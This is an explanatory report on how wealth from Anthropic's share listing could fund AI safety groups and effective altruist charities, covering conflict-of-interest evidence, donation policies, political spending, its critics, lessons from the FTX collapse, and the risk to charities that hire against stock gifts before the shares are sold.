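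### What drug research suggests

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap.

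Personal ties seem to matter as well. Ahn and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, examined 195 drug trials. Results were positive in 78% of the trials whose lead researcher had a financial tie to the drug's maker, such as consulting fees or stock, compared with 52% of the other trials. The association remained after Ahn and colleagues accounted for who had funded the trial. It doesn't prove the money changed the results, because companies may seek out researchers who work on promising drugs.

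These percentages can't be applied directly to AI safety. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, whereas an Anthropic engineer who donates to an evaluator does not choose its tests. But drug researchers usually have to register a trial and its main measurements in advance, while AI evaluators have no comparable rule. The medical evidence suggests looking for a moderate bias across many reports rather than for a few corrupt ones.

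### Testing the safeguards

A charity can end its own exposure to the share price by selling donated shares promptly, but most employees' stock is still under lock-up. Even after a sale, the donors' remaining wealth and future gifts depend on the company.

Having several funders protects a group more when those funders are independent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters. Each has a main backer who invested in Anthropic in 2021, so a fall in Anthropic's share price could affect all three. FAR.AI is still safer than with one funder, because the three employ different people and can disagree about grants. Coefficient Giving is slowly diversifying its own funding. According to Berger, more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion it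 directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR has since sought money elsewhere, including from the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR still depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, which donors cannot provide.

Published rules on donations vary widely.

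| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
| --- | --- |
| METR | Refuses money from the companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Astralis Foundation | Refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from companies developing the most advanced AI and, for now, from their employees |
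| Epoch AI | Accepts money from AI companies and lists gifts of $70,000 or more |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | Had not published a rule on employees' donations as of March 2026 |

METR told Transformer that its practice is much stricter than its written rule and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This is the best evidence that such rules can work. But under these rules, a group can refuse gifts from Anthropic's staff and still take money from a grantmaker with a stake in the company. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses this in its reporting, which helps readers judge the conflict but doesn't remove it.

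Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. This clearly excludes a reviewer who owns shares, but it may not exclude one who hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees.

Some donors want criticism even when it could cost them money. Moskovitz has repeatedly expressed concern that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. These measures could hurt Anthropic's business, so his priorities are strong evidence against the claim that its early investors only protect their shares. But Anthropic's employees will control far more stock, and most of them have no comparable public record.

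The last defence is that nobody else will pay. Berger told Semafor that philanthropy can act faster than government and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". According to TNW, Berger also observed that government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep staff. Astralis, which has more than a dozen donors in several countries, shows that a large fund can operate without money from AI companies or their employees. But the roughly $100 million it hopes to give this year is only about 5% of the field's total. If groups refused all money linked to AI shares, AI companies would face far less scrutiny, which they would probably welcome.

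### Political spending

Charities can publish research and do limited lobbying, but they cannot back candidates, so almost none of the stock that Anthropic's employees have pledged can go directly into elections. Political money comes from companies, from individuals' other wealth, and through groups with a different legal status.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The group educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards. Anthropic said it gave the money because AI was advancing so fast that transparency rules alone were no longer enough. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, if necessary, block a dangerous model. It also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips.

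Public First Action may not use either gift to influence an election. But money is interchangeable, so a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. The Transformer article *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Public First has supported Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI safety laws in New York and California. The $40 million is separate from the Public Benefit Fund, whose stock Anthropic has barred from political use.

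By the end of March, Anthropic employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 in 302 donations. The average donor gave just over $12,500, so there were only about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given about $300,000. Individuals may give a candidate at most $3,500 for a primary and $3,500 for a general election, but campaigns can spend this money as they like. Anthropic employees have also given $119,019 to AnthroPAC, a political action committee that the company set up in April.

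Super PACs can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a reader's comment on the Transformer article, Brockman and his wife have pledged it $50 million, more than Anthropic's two gifts combined. Anthropic's side therefore faces well-funded opposition, and counting only its spending would be misleading.

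### Critics of the movement's influence on AI policy

Some critics think the money will buy regulation that suits Anthropic. Bass describes a "regulatory capture machine", in which a company gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Bass argues that Anthropic stock pays for groups that publicise the dangers of AI and for evaluators who would benefit if governments required their tests. Bass singles out METR, saying it is "on Anthropic's payroll".

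The claim about METR is overstated, given its policy and its efforts to find other donors. Anthropic can reply that the laws it supports would let governments penalise it and block its products, but rules that are expensive to follow can still favour a company worth over $1 trillion over smaller competitors. The details of each proposal, such as whether it exempts small developers, are better evidence of this than who supports it.

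Others distrust effective altruism itself. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that the movement encourages rich technologists to believe they know better than everyone else where money should go. Shultz cites a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, choosing between two charities, judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's. Shultz finds it "unbecoming" to put numbers on lives for a charitable exercise.

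Defenders answer that anyone with a limited health budget makes such comparisons, and that writing them down lets others object. Amodei later changed his mind, according to The New York Times. Berger accepts that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage" but defends its aim of doing more good with each dollar. Neither answer addresses the concern about power. Even if their calculations are sound, a few donors with similar beliefs can shape a public debate about AI without persuading voters or being accountable to them.

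The sharpest critics are people in AI safety who fear that the money will soften opposition to the companies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it listed. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

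These critics' argument doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. Anthropic's employees presumably believe that a careful company can build advanced AI safely, so they will tend to fund research that helps companies do that. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. If donors pay for thousands of technical researchers and hardly any campaigners for a halt, the field will look more favourable to the companies even if nobody has changed their mind.

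Anthropic replied to Fortune that it has tried to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Its supporters can also argue that technical research would be useful even if governments ordered a halt, because someone would have to work out when it was safe to resume. Tallinn's grants show that people with Anthropic wealth can support strict limits. But Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, to get little of the employees' money. Grants made after the lock-up ends will show whether that prediction is right, at least where recipients name their donors.

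## The FTX collapse and what protects against a repeat

Effective altruism has lost a large sum in expected donations before. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, could no longer pay for the projects he had promised to support. Charities lost future grants and had to return money they had already received. Fraud is much less likely with Anthropic's donors, but charities could still repeat the mistake of hiring staff in expectation of gifts that depend on one volatile asset.

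### From the Future Fund to bankruptcy

Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give. As a student at MIT, he met William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and then took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX two years later. According to the Chinese business article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (Huxiu, 2026), FTX reached a valuation of $32 billion and Bankman-Fried had more than $10 billion before he turned 30. He said he would give nearly all of it away.

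In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund* set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. The fund particularly wanted projects that could grow to massive scale. By September it had committed about $160 million.

Two months later, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, saying that they could no longer process grants and that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

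A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, finding that he had been "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A federal court ruled against him again in August (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*).

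Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX could have repaid its customers. The appeals court found that this did not matter given the evidence of fraud and upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

### How the estate reclaimed gifts

A bankruptcy estate gathers a failed company's assets and uses them to pay its creditors. Under US law, it can reverse transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and often earlier under state laws, if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. A charity gives a donor nothing that creditors could sell, so the estate can try to recover donations even if the charity knew nothing of any fraud. The law shields some gifts by individuals from claims based on insolvency, but not gifts by companies.

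Suppose FTX gave a charity $1 million in May 2022, and the charity had spent it all on salaries by November. The estate could still demand the $1 million back, and the charity would have to find it elsewhere, perhaps from donors who had never dealt with FTX.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many of the movement's main organisations, repaid all $26,786,503 it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation, according to its *EV updates*. The British charity returned $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), so the American one returned $22.54 million. Effective Ventures said the money it repaid came either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported this use.

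BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings, and warned that other recipients might face claims. The estate had less reason to pursue small grants, because its most senior lawyers reportedly charged about $2,000 an hour. At that rate, one lawyer's 40-hour week would cost $80,000, more than some individual researchers received.

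People who had counted on unpaid grants had to look for other funders. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply, but it also paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future while it reassessed how much money would be available. One Effective Altruism Forum user recalls people leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups, then finding that funding had returned to its old level and many more people were competing for it. The user guessed that hundreds might have made career decisions they regretted, though nobody appears to have counted them.

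### FTX's lost stake in Anthropic

The investments that FTX's estate inherited included an early stake in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in late 2021, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not released Claude. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei, who shared his concern about powerful AI, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

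The estate sold the shares in 2024 to raise money for FTX's customers. In the first sale, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the holding. An Abu Dhabi investment company took $500 million worth and Jane Street $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. A second sale brought the total to about $1.336 billion. Grigera Naón wrongly attributes the whole purchase to Jane Street, but also names the Ford Foundation as a buyer, so part of the later gain went to a philanthropic institution.

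Huxiu puts FTX's holding at 44.54 million preferred shares. After Anthropic's ten-for-one split, they would convert into about 445.4 million common shares if they convert at the same rate as the stock Anthropic sold in 2026.

| | Part of Anthropic | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTX's purchase, 2021 | 13.56% | $1.12 | $500 million |
| The estate's sales, 2024 | 7.84% | $3.00 | $1.336 billion |
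| Offer price, November 2026 | about 2.5% | $83 | $37.0 billion |
| Close on 3 December 2026 | about 2.5% | about $121 | $53.9 billion |

The percentage fell because Anthropic kept issuing shares to other investors. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gets its figure by applying the 2024 percentage to a $1.5 trillion valuation, as if Anthropic had issued no new shares since. The result is more than three times what the stake would have been worth at the offer price.

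The estate's sale of the shares did not cost effective altruism $37 billion, because FTX's creditors had first claim on them and the court found that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on investments. The estate also could not reasonably ask customers to wait years for their savings in the hope that an AI company would succeed. In October 2024 it won court approval to repay them in full, as Fortune (2024) reported. Repayment was based on the value of their accounts when FTX failed, and bitcoin's price had nearly quadrupled by the time of the approval, so many customers still missed a large gain.

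### Damage to the movement and signs of recovery

The collapse hurt trust more than it hurt membership. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey effective altruists in December 2022. Respondents' satisfaction with the community had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, but was still around 7.5. About half had new concerns about the movement's central organisations, norms or leaders, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. The survey could not easily reach people who had already left, so it may understate the damage.

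Giving What We Can had roughly 8,000 lifetime pledges when FTX failed and passed 10,000 in 2025. Coefficient Giving and the main AI safety funders have also greatly increased their giving. But much of that increase comes from a few donors who had supported the movement long before FTX, so it is weak evidence that outsiders trust the movement again.

Effective altruism's public reputation has recovered less. In August, Semafor wrote that the movement was "still reckoning" with the collapse and with accusations that it had enabled Bankman-Fried. The collapse may also have made some Anthropic leaders reluctant to use the effective altruist label, though there are other reasons to avoid it.

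### What the charities reformed

Effective Ventures had grown much faster than its management. By late 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, but neither of its two charities had a chief executive. Its only in-house lawyer had started in July, worked on the British side and had no full-time American counterpart. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity after the collapse, describes these weaknesses in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024).

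The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found similar problems. One trustee of the British charity was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. It was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The charity also did not follow its own financial policies consistently as its income grew. But the commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money, and concluded that the trustees acted quickly and properly after the bankruptcy.

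According to Robinson, both charities made these changes:

- They hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff.
- They replaced every board member over the next few years and gave more weight to operational experience when choosing new ones.
- They began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than a set amount.
- They formalised the reporting of conflicts of interest and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.
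- They decided to close the umbrella organisation and turn its projects into independent charities.

Because of the last change, a troubled donor to one project no longer endangers a dozen others. But each new charity must now write its own rules and pay its own lawyers, which is harder for small groups.

Some members of the movement think its leaders have still not explained enough. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. But Effective Ventures did not publish the details, saying this could expose confidential sources and waive legal privileges. People could also have had concerns about Bankman-Fried without knowing of a crime. In 2023 Time magazine reported that some of the movement's leaders had heard repeated warnings about his conduct years earlier, and members have called for a broader public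 inquiry. Robinson acknowledges that silence from people with private information made it harder for the community to understand what had happened, but says Effective Ventures plans no further investigation.

Donor checks might not have prevented the losses. In 2021, a background check on Bankman-Fried would have found a celebrated businessman with no criminal record and well-known investors such as Sequoia Capital. Asking his former colleagues about him might have revealed more. A charity that limited how much of its spending depended on any one donor would have been safer even if its checks found nothing, but the summary of Effective Ventures' reforms includes no such limit and no minimum reserve.

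### How the Anthropic money differs

| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the money | A private company that misused customers' deposits | Shares that trade on the Nasdaq |
| Accounts | Falsified business records | Public filings with audited annual accounts |
| Donors | Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues | Seven founders and about 2,650 employees |
| Promises | Grants the fund could no longer honour | Revocable founders' pledges, plus more than 550 million shares reserved for the employee match |
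| Past gifts if the company fails | The estate could reclaim them | Probably safe |

Audits alone offer little protection, because FTX had them too. Two accounting firms approved its 2021 accounts, and one of them, Prager Metis, later paid to settle SEC charges over its work. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate. It also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", a status that exempts a company from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

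The greater protection is that many people outside Anthropic now have the information and the incentive to look for problems. Investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus, and short sellers can profit by exposing fraud. Anthropic has also had to publish bad news, such as an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Listed companies, including Enron, have committed huge frauds, but it is much harder to hide an $8 billion shortfall in public accounts than in those of a private company run by a few friends.

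Anthropic's donors are also less likely to all stop giving at once. FTX's giving depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune and ended when his business failed, whereas losing any one Anthropic employee's donations would barely affect the total.

The risk of having to repay old gifts is also smaller. Employees who donate their own shares take nothing from Anthropic's creditors. The company's match is in its own stock, not cash that creditors could claim. When a charity sells the shares, the money comes from investors, not from Anthropic. No court has ruled on this programme, but it looks very different from FTX giving away cash it owed to customers.

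### What the two windfalls have in common

A young, fast-growing company can lose most of its value without any fraud. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They make sense if Anthropic keeps growing very quickly, but they could become a heavy burden if demand falls short or a competitor overtakes it.

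Even a healthy company's shares can fall sharply. Facebook's parent, Meta, lost more than three-quarters of its market value between September 2021 and November 2022, and later recovered. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came largely from Facebook stock, so the movement's two biggest sources of money shrank in the same year, even though one was in social media and the other in cryptocurrency.

The movement is less diversified now. Its largest established funder owns a valuable stake in Anthropic, and so do the expected new donors. OpenAI stock would be a weak hedge, because bad news for AI would probably hurt both companies. An AI crash could therefore reduce Coefficient Giving's budget just when charities needed it to replace donations from Anthropic's staff.

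People are also counting on money they haven't received, as they did in 2022. If Anthropic's shares fell 70% from the offer price, to $24.90, the low case for effective altruist giving would fall from $25.5 billion to $7.7 billion, and the high case from $96.9 billion to $29.1 billion. Unlike FTX's promises, the shares would still be worth something, and charities could keep what they had already received. But a charity that had hired staff expecting the full amount would be in serious trouble.

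### A charity that hires too soon

Suppose a research group has 20 employees, each costing $200,000 a year including overheads. Other donors reliably cover its $4 million budget. An Anthropic employee tells the group to expect the proceeds of 50,000 shares from a donor-advised fund. At $83 a share, the proceeds would be $4.15 million, so the group immediately hires another 20 people, doubling its budget to $8 million.

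The price then falls 70% before the fund can sell. The gift is now worth $1.245 million, and the group's total income for the year is $5.245 million, which leaves it $2.755 million short. If the group acts at once, it can support 26 people on that income and must lay off 14.

Waiting makes the cuts much deeper. If the group keeps all 40 people for six months while it hopes for a recovery, it spends $4 million and has only $1.245 million left for the rest of the year. That pays for 12 people for six months. The group must then lay off 28 people, which is more than it hired, so it loses some of the staff it could easily afford before the gift.

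| What the group and its donor do | New staff | Money from the gift | Result for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire everyone before the shares are sold | 20 | $1.245 million | $2.755 million short |
| Sell the shares before the fall, then hire | 20 | $4.15 million | $150,000 left over |
| Hire only after the cash arrives | 6 | $1.245 million | $45,000 left over |

The fund can best protect a charity by selling the shares as soon as the lock-up allows and paying the grant in cash. If the donor wants to support the charity for several years, the fund can sell enough shares at the start to cover every year. Selling early can mean missing a rise in the price, as it has for the donor-advised funds that sold Anthropic stock in the spring. But a crash would hurt a charity whose staff depend on the money much more than a somewhat larger budget would help it.

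Reserves help when an early sale is impossible. If the group had saved $2 million, half its original annual budget, it could cover the shortfall of about $230,000 a month for almost nine months. That might be enough time to find another donor or shrink by not replacing people who leave. The reserve would need to be in cash or safe bonds, because a reserve of Anthropic shares would lose 70% of its value at the same time.

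The group could also hire in stages. It might recruit managers and a few researchers with the first payment and promise the remaining jobs only when the next one arrives, or offer contracts that end when the funding does. This would slow its work, and some good candidates would go elsewhere. How much a charity loses by being cautious also depends on what it buys. A charity that mainly distributes bed nets can order fewer next year, but a research group that spends nearly everything on salaries can shrink only by losing people it took years to train.
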